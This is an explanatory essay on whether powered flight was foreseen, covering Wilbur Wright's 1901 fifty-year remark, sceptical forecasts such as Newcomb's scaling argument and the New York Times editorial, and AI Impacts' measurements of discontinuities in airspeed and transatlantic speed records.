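# Was powered flight foreseen? The predictions of 1901 to 1903 and AI Impacts' measurements of flight records

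## Flying machines up to 1901 and Wilbur Wright's fifty-year remark

On 17 December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright, brothers who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, flew an engine-driven aeroplane with a pilot aboard near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Historians usually count this as the first powered, controlled flight by a heavier-than-air machine. In 1908 Wilbur told an audience in Paris that in 1901 he had assured his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. Writers on technology have often repeated the story to show that even the people closest to an invention can fail to predict it.

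Whether people at the time expected powered flight is a separate question from whether the brothers' aeroplane, now known as the Wright Flyer, jumped above the trend of earlier flight records, which the research group AI Impacts has tried to measure. An invention can surprise everyone and still fall on a steady trend, or be expected by everyone and still far exceed it. Wilbur's remark bears only on what people expected, and its value as evidence even for that depends on what he actually said and how his week had been going.

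### Flight before 1901

Balloons had carried people since 1783. A balloon floats because it weighs less than the air it pushes aside, and an airship is a balloon with an engine and steering. A heavier-than-air machine is held up by air moving over its wings, so it must keep moving through the air to stay up. It can glide without an engine, losing height as it goes, or make a short hop with an engine but no working controls. By 1901, nobody had achieved powered, controlled flight in such a machine, with an engine keeping it up and a pilot balancing and steering it.

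Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had gone furthest with gliders. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* recounts that he measured the lift of curved wings and made a table that other experimenters could use to calculate the wing area they needed for a given weight and speed. From 1891 he flew sixteen gliders, steering by swinging his body. In 1896 one of them stalled, and he fell fifty feet and died the next day. Experimenters with engines had achieved less. Clément Ader's steam-driven Éole hopped 185 feet in 1890 at a height of eight inches. Hiram Maxim's four-ton biplane lifted a few inches off its rails in 1894 and crashed. Samuel Langley's steam-driven models, the Aerodromes of 1896, flew well but carried no one.

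In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a paper he read to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright (1901) divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering. He thought the first two were already partly solved. Pilots lacked practice, and Wilbur estimated that Lilienthal had spent a total of about five hours in the air in five years. The brothers therefore began with gliders and a new method of control, which tilted or levelled the machine by twisting its wings.

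### The remark and its versions

The best source for the remark is a speech Wilbur himself gave in Paris on 5 November 1908. He was at an Aéro-Club de France banquet to receive two gold medals and a prize of 5,000 francs, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's dated chronology, *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. In the English version in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". He said that the brothers were flying two years later, and that the shock had made him refrain from prediction ever since. Quotewise's version replaces "inability as a prophet" with "impotence" and adds that he distrusted himself. The two versions look like translations of one French text, though loose copying would also explain the differences. The exact phrasing is therefore unreliable, but both versions give the same year,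 listener and fifty-year figure.

Wilbur's account is good evidence that he said something like this to Orville, because he was admitting a mistake and Orville was alive to contradict him. It is weaker evidence that he said fifty years. Seven years had passed, and as he was accepting a medal for flying, he had good reason to sharpen the contrast between his prediction and his success. Despite his vow not to make predictions, he said in the same speech that he was certain the future of aviation would be "magnificent".

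Wilbur gave another version in testimony during the brothers' later patent litigation, where he recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. He was under oath, which gives the account some weight, but he was also defending a patent, and the invention would seem more impressive if the problem had looked hopeless in 1901. He also emphasised how hopeless flight had seemed in a deposition of 1909, which the Smithsonian's *The Flight Forebears* reproduces, saying that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". Still, the prediction he recalled is broadly consistent with the Paris speech. Wilbur was thirty-four in the summer of 1901, so fifty years would have made him eighty-four, an age that a man of his generation was unlikely to reach.

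The most quoted version of Wilbur's remark is also the most extreme. *The Wright Brothers* (Kelly, 1943) reports that on the way home from Kitty Hawk he declared that man would not fly within a thousand years. This deserves to be taken seriously because Fred Kelly was the brothers' authorised biographer, and Orville, the only other person known to have heard the remark, read and corrected the manuscript. But the book came out forty-two years after the journey, and Kelly paraphrased the remark rather than quoting it. Other parts of his account of that summer also need care. He reported that the brothers believed, from published figures, that they had broken every distance record for gliding, but their best glide of 1901 was 389 feet, and Wilbur himself credited Lilienthal with a few of more than 1,000 feet. *Time* has since presented Kelly's paraphrase as a direct quotation and called it a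 prediction of 1901. "A thousand years" is an expression of exasperation, and is very weak evidence of how long Wilbur thought flight would take.

One document, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), dates from the week itself. Wilbur wrote this letter on 22 August, the day he reached home, to report on the season to Chanute, the Chicago engineer who had become the brothers' mentor. The letter is glum. Rain had fallen for four days, the last week had brought little, and one discovery "completely upsets our theories" about what made the machine turn. Wilbur also wrote that the brothers might go back in October, though he thought this very doubtful. That he considered returning so soon suggests he did not think flight was fifty or a thousand years away.

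### Why the 1901 glider disappointed

The brothers' first glider, in 1900, had already lifted less than Lilienthal's table predicted. According to the table, a wind of about 21 miles an hour would hold it up with a man aboard and its wings tilted at 3° to the wind. In practice it took about 25 miles an hour and a tilt closer to 20°. For 1901 they almost doubled the wing area and gave the wings the deeper curve on which Lilienthal had based his table, but the new machine was worse in several ways.

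The glider was hard to control at first. On its first day, it needed the full power of the front rudder, which governed climbing and diving, to keep it from plunging into the ground or pitching up until it lost all forward speed. The brothers traced this to the deep curve of the wings. As the wing came down to small angles, the point where the lift acted stopped moving forward and moved backward instead. They flattened the wings and regained control, but then found that twisting the wings to raise one side sometimes made that side sink, which upset their theories. Kelly explained that the wing at the steeper angle met more resistance and slowed down, losing more lift from the drop in speed than it gained from the angle.

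Then there was the lift. The brothers calculated it with the standard equation of the day:

lift = pressure coefficient × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The pressure coefficient is the force in pounds that a wind of one mile an hour exerts on a flat plate of one square foot facing it squarely. The accepted figure was 0.005, which engineers traced to John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century designer of windmills, although published values ran as low as 0.0027. The lift coefficient is the fraction of that force that a given wing turns into lift at a given angle. Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for a curved wing at 3°.

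Wilbur's paper gives the area as 308 square feet, which matches the 290 that Kelly gives for the wings plus 18 for the front rudder, and the design wind as 17 miles an hour. The calculated lift was therefore 0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545, or about 243 pounds. The glider and its operator together weighed 240 pounds, so a 17-mile-an-hour wind should have just carried them both. At Kitty Hawk, a wind that the brothers measured at 17 miles an hour would not hold up even the empty machine, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur put the real lift at "scarcely one-third" of the calculated amount, or about 80 pounds.

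The brothers came to suspect Smeaton's figure and, from their own flight measurements, correctly settled on about 0.0033. NASA derives the modern value, 0.00326, from the density of air and the measured drag of a flat plate as 1.28 × ½ × 0.00237 × (88/60)², where the last term converts miles per hour into feet per second. Using 0.0033 in the example lowers the calculated lift from 243 pounds to 160. The pressure coefficient therefore explains about half of the shortfall of roughly 160 pounds, and the prediction is still twice the lift the glider produced.

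Wilbur's printed paper gives three other causes. The brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, Lilienthal's figure of 0.545 was nearly 50 per cent above what the brothers' own tests indicated, and two stacked wings lift a little less per square foot than a single wing. Applying the first two corrections in turn gives the following results.

| Change to the calculation | Pressure coefficient | True wind (mph) | Lift coefficient | Lift (lb) |
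|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design figures | 0.005 | 17 | 0.545 | 243 |
| Brothers' pressure coefficient | 0.0033 | 17 | 0.545 | 160 |
| Wind gauge corrected | 0.0033 | 14.8 | 0.545 | 121 |
| Lift coefficient corrected | 0.0033 | 14.8 | 0.363 | 81 |

The last figure is almost exactly one-third of the first. The match is partly luck, since Wilbur's percentages were round numbers and the table leaves out the effect of stacking the wings. Three moderate errors had multiplied together, and on the journey home in August the brothers could not yet tell them apart. They knew only that a machine built from published data gave a third of the lift the data predicted. Kelly described Wilbur as ready to drop the experiments, because if the published science was worthless, two bicycle makers would have to redo it themselves.

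### From August 1901 to the glider of 1902

Chanute (1901) was more encouraging. He answered Wilbur's letter the next day, calling it "quite an achievement" to have glided that season with wings wider than any he had dared to use himself. Within a week he invited Wilbur to address the Western Society of Engineers on 18 September. Kelly thought the brothers might have stopped without Chanute's prodding.

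The paper Wilbur read there sounds more optimistic than his remark that flight was fifty years away. Once someone solved balancing and steering, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He thought a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably drive a machine with a man on it, and called such an engine "entirely practicable". He guessed that the first flying machines might not go much faster than 20 miles an hour.

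Some of the confidence in these passages may date from the autumn rather than from 18 September. The paper was printed in December, after the brothers had cut its harsher criticism of the published tables, and it refers to laboratory tests that they were still running. Either way, the passages were written within four months of the journey home.

Orville worried that his brother's paper would denounce eminent men on thin evidence, so he ran tests by blowing air through an old starch box, with a small curved surface and a flat one balanced against each other inside. After a day's work, he had found errors in the published figures. The brothers also built a rig around a bicycle wheel, on which a curved wing and a flat plate pushed in opposite directions. They set the wing at the angle where, by Lilienthal's table, the two forces should have cancelled out. According to the U.S. Centennial of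 Flight Commission, the wheel turned, so either the table or Smeaton's coefficient had to be wrong.

Neither device could show by how much, so the brothers built a better wind tunnel. Its balance compared the lift of a model wing with the drag of a flat plate of the same area, which gave the lift coefficient without Smeaton's number. They tested more than fifty models. The results were more favorable to Lilienthal than Wilbur's paper had been. NASA notes that Lilienthal's figures were correct for the wings he had used, which were short with curved outlines, but did not apply to the Wrights' long, rectangular wings. The thought that had most discouraged Wilbur in August, that the published science was worthless, was largely mistaken.

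The brothers designed their 1902 glider using their own coefficients. To fix the trouble with turning, they gave it a vertical tail, an idea they took from the failures of 1901. The glider's lift was close to their calculations, and the next step was to add an engine.

### A forecast or a bad week?

Wilbur's fifty-year remark is compatible with his earlier statements, although his letters make it look like a sudden loss of faith. In those letters he was confident that flight was possible, but he did not say when it would come. In May 1900 he introduced himself to Chanute as a man "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", and that September he told his father that he saw a slight chance of fame and fortune in it. In his first letter to the Smithsonian Institution, in 1899, he hoped only to help "the future worker who will attain final success", as NASA quotes him. Even in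 the Chicago paper, where he was most hopeful, he gave no date beyond calling flight a problem for the twentieth century.

Wilbur had no earlier timetable for the remark to overturn. He seems to have put a number on flight only once before 1903, in private, at the end of a wet and baffling month, and he was working on the problem again within weeks. The remark is a poor example of expert forecasting because he had not arrived at 1951 by weighing the evidence. Only a wrong constant, a wind gauge that read high, and a table for wings of another shape stood between him and a workable design, and two men with a home-made wind tunnel could correct all three in a few months. In August 1901, Wilbur had no way of knowing that the remaining errors were so small.

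## What scientists and newspapers expected, 1901 to 1908

The scientists who doubted flight published their opinions, often with reasons, so their forecasts are easier to check than Wilbur Wright's fifty-year remark, which he made to one listener. Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of the time, made the fullest case against flight. In September 1901, he wrote in "Is the Airship Coming?", an article in McClure's Magazine, that carrying even one man through the air at will would require "some new metal or some new force". He published a second article, "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", in the Independent, a weekly, on 22 October 1903, and reprinted it with changes in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906).

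### Newcomb's scaling argument

Newcomb imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice the size of the other in every dimension. Weight depends on volume, so the larger machine weighs 2³ = 8 times as much. Its wings have only 2² = 4 times the area, so each doubling halves the lift per pound of machine. According to *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the Independent article, Newcomb considered this difficulty more fundamental than any other he raised.

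He illustrated it with a machine that would fit in a watch case and carry a button. At twice the size, he wrote, it might carry two or three buttons but never more than four. His numbers work if, for example, the machine weighs 1 unit, the button weighs 3, and the wings can lift 4. After two doublings in size, the wings could lift only the machine itself.

| Size | Weight of machine | Weight the wings hold up | Left for cargo |
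|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 (one button) |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 (two to three buttons) |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 8 | 512 | 256 | cannot fly |

Newcomb saw the same rule in nature, where the most numerous fliers are insects and the condor reportedly struggles to take off after a heavy meal. In 1901 he concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

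The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can recover its lost lift by flying √2 times as fast, or about 41 per cent faster. Newcomb himself explained in the second article that a flat plane could bear any weight if it moved fast enough. Flying faster takes more power. If drag stays in proportion to weight, the power needed is proportional to weight times speed, so it rises 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3 times, while the weight rises 8 times. The doubled machine therefore needs 41 per cent more power per pound, and a machine four times the size needs twice as much. The argument shows only that a larger machine needs a better engine, not that it cannot fly.

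Newcomb also assumed that a larger machine would be an enlarged copy of a smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell objected that a designer could change the model instead, in effect combining many small machines. Newcomb accepted this and limited his law to machines of a single design, but asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand little flyers. A biplane partly answers his question, because it doubles the wing area without making either wing longer, and the struts and wires between the wings make a stiff frame out of light parts.

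The wings Newcomb thought impossible were already close to existing. In 1901 he asked for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, or about half a pound per square foot. The glider the Wrights flew that summer, made of wood, cloth and wire, weighed about a third of a pound per square foot and was strong enough to carry a man.

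His other objection was about landing. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), a page on a website of historical curiosities, reproduces the passage from the Independent in which he asked how a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second would ever stop. He thought the machine would drop once it slowed down. But he was picturing a plane of only 100 square feet at a slight tilt. Gliders with larger wings, tilted more steeply, carried men at 20 to 30 miles an hour, or 30 to 45 feet per second, and their pilots had been landing them since 1891. A powered machine with such wings could also glide when its engine stopped, so it would not fall "like a wounded bird," as he had claimed in 1901.

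Newcomb ruled out less than popular accounts suggest. He thought it as good as proved that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make "a practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances". He thought this might change if someone found a way to reverse gravity, or found both a new form of force and a substance a hundred times as strong as steel. According to Today in Science History, he wrote in the Independent that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to see natural forces capable of carrying people between continents faster than a bird. In the 1906 book, published after the Wrights had flown, he changed this to the less hopeful "not impossible".

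Newcomb's forecast was wrong even with his conditions. The Wrights flew eight weeks after the Independent article, with wood, cloth, steel wire and a petrol engine. Those first flights were too short to refute a claim about long distances, but by October 1905 the brothers could circle a field near Dayton for more than half an hour. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" against him in 1911, by which time aeroplanes had clearly flown long distances.

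### Melville and Kelvin

Rear Admiral George Melville, the engineer-in-chief of the U.S. Navy, published his doubts in the North American Review in December 1901. In the passages that Futility Closet (2012) reproduces, he wrote that no field had produced so little from so much inventive effort, and that man was "no nearer fulfillment than he was ages ago". He was referring to "a commercial solution of the problem", a harder test than getting one man into the air. A much-quoted phrase from the same article, "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd", described confident prophecies of success rather than flying machines themselves. Still, he was wrong about how far flight had progressed by 1901. Lilienthal had glided more than 1,000 feet, and one of Langley's models had flown half a mile under its own power.

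Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the day, declined to join Britain's Aeronautical Society in a letter of 8 December 1896, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". Pritchard (1956) reproduces the letter, which gives no reasons, in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*. Kelvin is famous for a slightly stronger line, "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", but Today in Science History lists it as a misquotation with no known authentic source in those words.

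Kelvin went further in a newspaper interview in April 1902, saying that no balloon and no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. He argued that no motive power could drive a balloon through the air. Six months earlier, Alberto Santos-Dumont had won the Deutsch Prize in Paris by steering a petrol-driven airship 3½ miles out and back in half an hour, as Chanute recounted in an article that Today in Science History reproduces. His flight showed that an engine could drive a balloon, though over a much shorter distance than the Atlantic crossing the interviewer had asked about.

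### Langley's Aerodromes

Samuel Langley, an astronomer and physicist who headed the Smithsonian Institution, had more reason for confidence than anyone else in America. In May 1896 his Aerodrome No. 5, an unmanned steam-driven model weighing more than 20 pounds, flew for 90 seconds and covered over half a mile at about 25 miles an hour. So a much larger machine had already flown five years before Newcomb predicted an insect-sized one. In 1898 the War Department gave Langley $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man. His assistant Charles Manly developed a 52-horsepower petrol engine for it and agreed to be the pilot.

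Langley launched the machine from the roof of a houseboat on the Potomac River. *The Langley Aerodrome*, an account from inside the project, argues that it needed a launching device because a flying machine needs initial speed at least as much as a large bird, which must run before it can take off. One bird's tracks showed a run of 20 yards. This launch method gave Manly no chance to practise, however, whereas the Wrights had learned to balance and steer in gliders.

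On 7 October 1903 Langley's Aerodrome left its track and dropped into the river. His team tried again on 8 December. *Accidents to the Lebaudy and Langley Flying Machines*, a magazine report of the time, reported that the machine darted upward, turned over in a circle and struck the bottom, and that the crew dragged the wreck out of the mud. Manly, the pilot, was unhurt in both attempts.

Langley blamed the launching gear for the Aerodrome's failure, but the wings were probably also too weak. The aviator Glenn Curtiss got it off the water in 1914 after making more than thirty changes, including stronger spars and ribs. Newcomb's scaling law applies better to Langley's machine than to the Wrights', because Langley had enlarged a successful model to about four times its size with much the same design, and a frame that holds together at one size can break at four times that size.

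### The New York Times and its million years

Newspapers mocked the October failure. The New York Times called the machine "a complete failure" in the front-page headline of *Flying Machine Fiasco* (1903), and the next day, 9 October, it printed the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer joked that Manly wore his cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere, and noted that Langley had "prudently remained in Washington".

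The writer then made two arguments. The first was that no builder can make a machine exactly as its designer calculates it, even though Langley's calculations were probably right. Most machines tolerate small errors, but he thought a flying machine probably would not. This was a reasonable worry in 1903, although a pilot who can correct the machine's balance in flight removes much of the need for exactness.

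The famous number came from the second argument. The writer supposed that a bird that needs to fly keeps trying, and so helps its own evolution along, while a machine is passive matter. He allowed a thousand years for a bird with rudimentary wings to become a good flier, and ten thousand for a bird with none. He then supposed that mathematicians and mechanics, working without a break, might produce a real flying machine "in from one million to ten million years". The machine figures are exactly a thousand times the bird figures, and the editorial gives no reason for that multiple. The bird figures were careless too, since wings take far longer than ten thousand years to evolve.

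The number was a jibe at Langley, and the wording shows that the writer didn't mean it as a serious prediction. He introduced it with "it might be assumed", and added that inventors would meanwhile have to remove such "little drawbacks" as the relation between weight and strength. But he did think poorly of the research, because he ended by suggesting that the effort "might be employed more profitably" elsewhere.

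After the second crash, the paper repeated this advice without jokes. Its editorial of 10 December, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money on "airship experiments", since life was short and he could do greater things. The Wrights flew a week later. This second editorial is better evidence of what the paper expected, although it gives no estimate of how many years flight would take.

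Other publications were kinder. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, published in a magazine of the time, described the hostile newspaper comment as more regrettable than the crash itself and argued that Langley deserved full credit for years of serious work.

### The people who expected success

Most of the optimists had built something that left the ground. In 1897, after his models had flown, Langley wrote that the "great universal highway overhead" was soon to open. Maxim recalled that when he began his experiments, few people believed that a large heavier-than-air machine would ever rise under its own power. His biplane did so briefly in 1894. Newcomb knew about this trial, but he took Maxim's failure to follow it up as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable.

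Baden Baden-Powell, the army officer who had invited Kelvin to join the Aeronautical Society, had gone up on man-lifting kites. Pritchard recounts that he wrote in April 1897 that aerial navigation was "no mere wild dream" and would very probably be prominent in the next great war. His prediction included airships, and he imagined one over St Paul's Cathedral with a load of dynamite. German airships bombed London in the First World War.

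Chanute surveyed earlier experiments in his book Progress in Flying Machines (1894) and asked in its *Conclusion* how so many failures could help towards "eventual success". In March 1904 he wrote in Popular Science Monthly that the Wrights seemed to have produced a successful machine. In the same article, which Today in Science History reproduces, he still expected aeroplanes to remain small and unsuitable for commerce, because weight grows with the cube of size and wing area only with the square. Chanute accepted Newcomb's law, but he used it to predict how large aeroplanes would become rather than whether one could fly.

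The novelist H. G. Wells made the clearest dated forecast. In Anticipations (1901), he wrote that a successful aeroplane would have flown and come home safely long before 2000, and very probably before 1950. He based this on the work of Langley, Lilienthal, Maxim, Chanute and the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher. Like Chanute, he did not expect flight to matter much for transport.

### Comparing the forecasts

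| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | When | Own work on flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin | 1896, 1902 | No practical flying machine | Never | None |
| Baden-Powell | 1897 | Aircraft prominent in war | The next great war | Man-lifting kites |
| Langley | 1897 | The air opens to travel | Soon | Powered models |
| Newcomb | 1901, 1903 | No practicable man-carrying machine from known materials and forces | Until a great discovery | None |
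| Wells | 1901 | An aeroplane flies and lands safely | Very probably before 1950 | None |
| Melville | 1901 | No commercial solution in sight | No date | None |
| New York Times | October 1903 | A machine that really flies | One to ten million years, as a joke | None |

Melville and Kelvin were writing about commercial or practical use, and Newcomb's final claim was about long distances, so the first powered flight in December 1903 did not prove them wrong. All three expected too little, but it took several more years of flying to show this.

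The people closest to the work were the most hopeful. This does not show that practical experience made them better forecasters, because people who think a problem can't be solved seldom spend years on it. Langley correctly expected that men would soon fly, but he mistakenly thought his own machine was ready. Wells is a more useful case because he had built nothing and had no project to defend. He reached a sensible forecast by reading about the experimenters' work.

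Wells thought flight would very probably happen by 1950, so the Wrights' success in 1903 fits his forecast, although he gave no sign of expecting it so early. Wilbur's estimate of fifty years gave almost the same date, but he meant that men would have to wait that long, and he was wrong by forty-eight years.

Wells differed from the sceptics mainly in his attention to recent results. The sceptics' forecasts were bad partly because they were wrong about what aircraft could already do. Newcomb wrote about insect-sized flyers after Langley's model had flown half a mile over a river, and Kelvin denied that an engine could drive a balloon after Santos-Dumont had done it.

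### Slow recognition, 1904 to 1908

Many people also failed to notice powered flight after it happened, for reasons that had little to do with forecasting. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2009), the flights of December 1903 had only five eyewitnesses and left little photographic evidence, and for years the Wright brothers had trouble getting official recognition. They flew near Dayton in 1904 and 1905, including a 24-mile flight on 5 October 1905. They then stopped flying until 1908, fearing that rivals would copy the machine, and refused to demonstrate it without a contract.

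In January 1906 Scientific American argued, in an article on the brothers' "fabled performances", that American reporters would surely have found out about the flights if they had taken place. The editors were judging reports of past flights, so their doubts are not evidence that experts cannot predict inventions. The doubts were not unreasonable, because many inventors had made false claims and the Wrights would show very little. The magazine then wrote to people who had seen the flights, and by April it accepted their accounts.

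In February 1907, *The Mastery of the Air*, a periodical article, still treated the Wrights' flights as a claim, and contrasted them with Santos-Dumont, who had flown an aeroplane in public in Paris the previous autumn. A year later, *The Progress of Aviation* ranked the French aviator Henri Farman first among aviators for winning a £2,000 prize, which required him to fly 500 metres out and 500 metres back. More than two years earlier, the Wrights had flown almost forty times as far.

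Public flights settled the matter in 1908. Wilbur flew before a crowd at a racecourse near Le Mans on 8 August, and in September Orville stayed up for more than an hour in front of army officers and spectators at Fort Myer, Virginia. Newcomb still had doubts. *The Limits of Flight*, published in New Zealand's Dominion on 19 October 1908, reported that his essay in the September issue of the Nineteenth Century, a British monthly, disputed the popular belief that flight had made great practical progress. He had probably written the essay before Orville's long flights, but the brothers had flown 24 miles in 1905, and witnesses had confirmed their flights in print more than two years before the essay appeared.

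## AI Impacts' measurements of flight records, 2015 to 2022

The disbelief that met the Wrights' flights does not show whether the Wright Flyer was far ahead of earlier records. AI Impacts, founded by researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, developed a way to answer such questions because it wanted to know whether AI is likely to improve in sudden leaps. It reasoned that the frequency of leaps in other technologies would give a baseline. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, it offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. The updated version of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that by 2020 the group had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of pyramids to the speed of aircraft.

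### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden progress and looked for a metric for each, meaning a quantity whose record they could follow over time. At each new record they decided which stretch of the past looked like a single trend, then took the average yearly progress between the first and last points of that stretch. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years' worth of progress that arrived early. For a trend that rises by a steady amount each year, the formula is:

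discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ past yearly gain − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, a record of 600 units has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the past rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. By the same method, a record that doesn't change for a century and then gains exactly the expected progress all at once has a discontinuity of zero.

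Many technologies improve by a steady percentage instead. For these exponential trends the same reasoning applies to ratios:

discontinuity = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate) − years since the last record

At 600 units, a gain of 2 units a year is growth of a third of one per cent. If the trend kept growing at that percentage, it would take about 86 years to reach 800, so the same jump would equal 81 years of progress rather than 95. The two answers differ much more for fast-growing technologies. AI Impacts generally treats a series as linear if it does not curve upward, and leans towards exponential when the shape is ambiguous.

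A jump worth 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity, and one worth at least 100 is large. A researcher then judges whether the discontinuity is robust, meaning that the past trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. Sparse or noisy data can easily make a jump look large. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 48 events that were at least ten years ahead of a best-guess trend but whose past trends were too unclear for the result to be remarkable.

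AI Impacts also normally refuses to test a point with fewer than two earlier ones, since there is no trend to compare it with.

### The airspeed records

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976. The group found one discontinuity of more than ten years, in March 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British supersonic research jet, flew at 1,132 mph. The previous record, set seven months earlier by an American F-100C Super Sabre, was 822 mph. Records had been rising by about 16 mph a year, so the gain of 310 mph was equal to 19.4 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the seven months between the two records leaves a discontinuity of just under 19 years.

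The discontinuity depends largely on the choice of a straight line for the earlier trend. The Wrights estimated the Flyer's airspeed in 1903 at 31 mph, and growth from that speed to 822 mph in 1955 averages about 6.5 per cent a year. On that exponential trend, the Fairey's gain equals only about five years of progress, and the discontinuity disappears. The result also depends on which aircraft are eligible. An American rocket plane had reached 1,650 mph in 1953, but a bomber had carried it into the air, and AI Impacts understood its list to cover only aircraft that could take off under their own power.

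AI Impacts reports that the speed record grew by 16 mph a year before the Fairey and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The second figure seems to start from the Super Sabre's record, so it includes the Fairey's jump. From the Fairey's record to the 2,070 mph record of 1965, growth was about 103 mph a year, still more than six times the earlier rate.

The Flyer is the first entry in the series, at 6.82 mph. That is its groundspeed on the first flight of 17 December, when it covered 120 feet in about 12 seconds against a strong wind. Using the estimated airspeed instead adds less than a year to the Fairey's discontinuity, so the error matters little. But the series has no earlier aeroplane to compare with the Flyer, and under AI Impacts' own rule, neither of the first two entries can count as a discontinuity. The study therefore gives no evidence about whether the Flyer was a discontinuity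 in 1903, although a reader who saw only the headline result might think the study had found that it was not.

### Crossing the Atlantic

Comparing the Flyer with older technology requires a metric that also applies to ships, so Grace used the speed of crossing the Atlantic. She gave the Flyer's top speed as 30 mph, about the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. This test is looser than the formula because it uses the date when liners caught up rather than the trend before 1903.

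Even six years is generous, because 30 mph was a momentary maximum for the Flyer but an average over thousands of miles for the liner, as Grace points out in a footnote. She wrote that on a consistent measure the Flyer was "probably not ahead of the trend at all". The headwind makes the comparison worse for the Flyer, since an ocean crossing depends on groundspeed. On its first flight, the Flyer's groundspeed was almost exactly the 6.7 mph (5.8 knots) that AI Impacts gives as the average for Columbus's second voyage in 1493.

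Sixteen years later, in June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown broke the same record by flying a modified Vickers Vimy bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots (122 mph). The liner record had stood at about 26 knots since 1909, so the gain was 80 knots. AI Impacts measured this as a discontinuity of 351 years, or 352 elsewhere in the study. Adding the ten years since 1909 makes the gain equal to 361 years of progress, which implies that ships had been improving by only about 0.22 knots a year.

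This is one of the project's firmer results. Passenger lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, so records from 1841 to 1909 are plentiful and probably nearly complete for passenger steamships. AI Impacts could not rule out that some other type of boat was faster, but it would have had to be several times as fast as the best liner to account for the jump.

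Aeroplanes were already fast before 1919. The table compares the fastest and longest aeroplane flights with the Atlantic record. Different aeroplanes usually made the fastest and longest flights, and the speeds for 1914 and 1919 are unofficial.

| Year | Fastest aeroplane (mph) | Longest flight (miles) | Fastest Atlantic crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 31 (estimated airspeed) | 0.16 | Ship, below 30 mph |
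| 1905 | 38 | 24 | Ship, below 30 mph |
| 1909 | 48 | 146 | Ship, about 30 mph |
| 1912 | 108 | 628 | Ship, about 30 mph |
| 1914 | 135 | 1,181 | Ship, about 30 mph |
| 1919 | 191 | 1,884 | Aeroplane, 122 mph |

By 1909 the best aeroplanes were much faster than any liner, but none could fly more than a tenth of the roughly 1,600 miles needed for a non-stop crossing. Only a completed crossing could set an Atlantic speed record, so each year's gain in speed had no effect on the record until aeroplanes had enough range, when the accumulated gains raised it all at once. Stopping on the way did not help much. The first aerial crossing in stages came only a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight and took more than ten days, although its longest hop covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours.

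The jump required aeroplanes to be improving faster than ships while a limit unrelated to speed, their range, kept them from competing. If aeroplanes had improved only as slowly as ships, they would have reached the necessary range at little more than a liner's speed. The war may also have enlarged the jump, since the Daily Mail's prize for a non-stop crossing was suspended until peace returned, and by then the competitors had better aircraft.

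Grace found the same pattern in the first intercontinental missile of 1957, which advanced the speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic by about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and by her rough calculation it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. She noted that someone who watched rocket speeds rising could have predicted the jump. Similarly, anyone with a list of aeroplane speeds and ranges in 1914 could have seen that a flight across the Atlantic would break the liners' speed record, and a newspaper had already offered a prize for the crossing.

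### Height

Altitude has no such threshold, because an aeroplane at ten feet has an altitude just as a balloon at 10,000 feet does. Early aeroplanes flew much lower than balloons. The Wrights' record in 1905 was about 50 feet (15 metres), and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) estimates that a good throw can send a rock up about 25 metres. A balloon had reached 7,280 metres in 1803.

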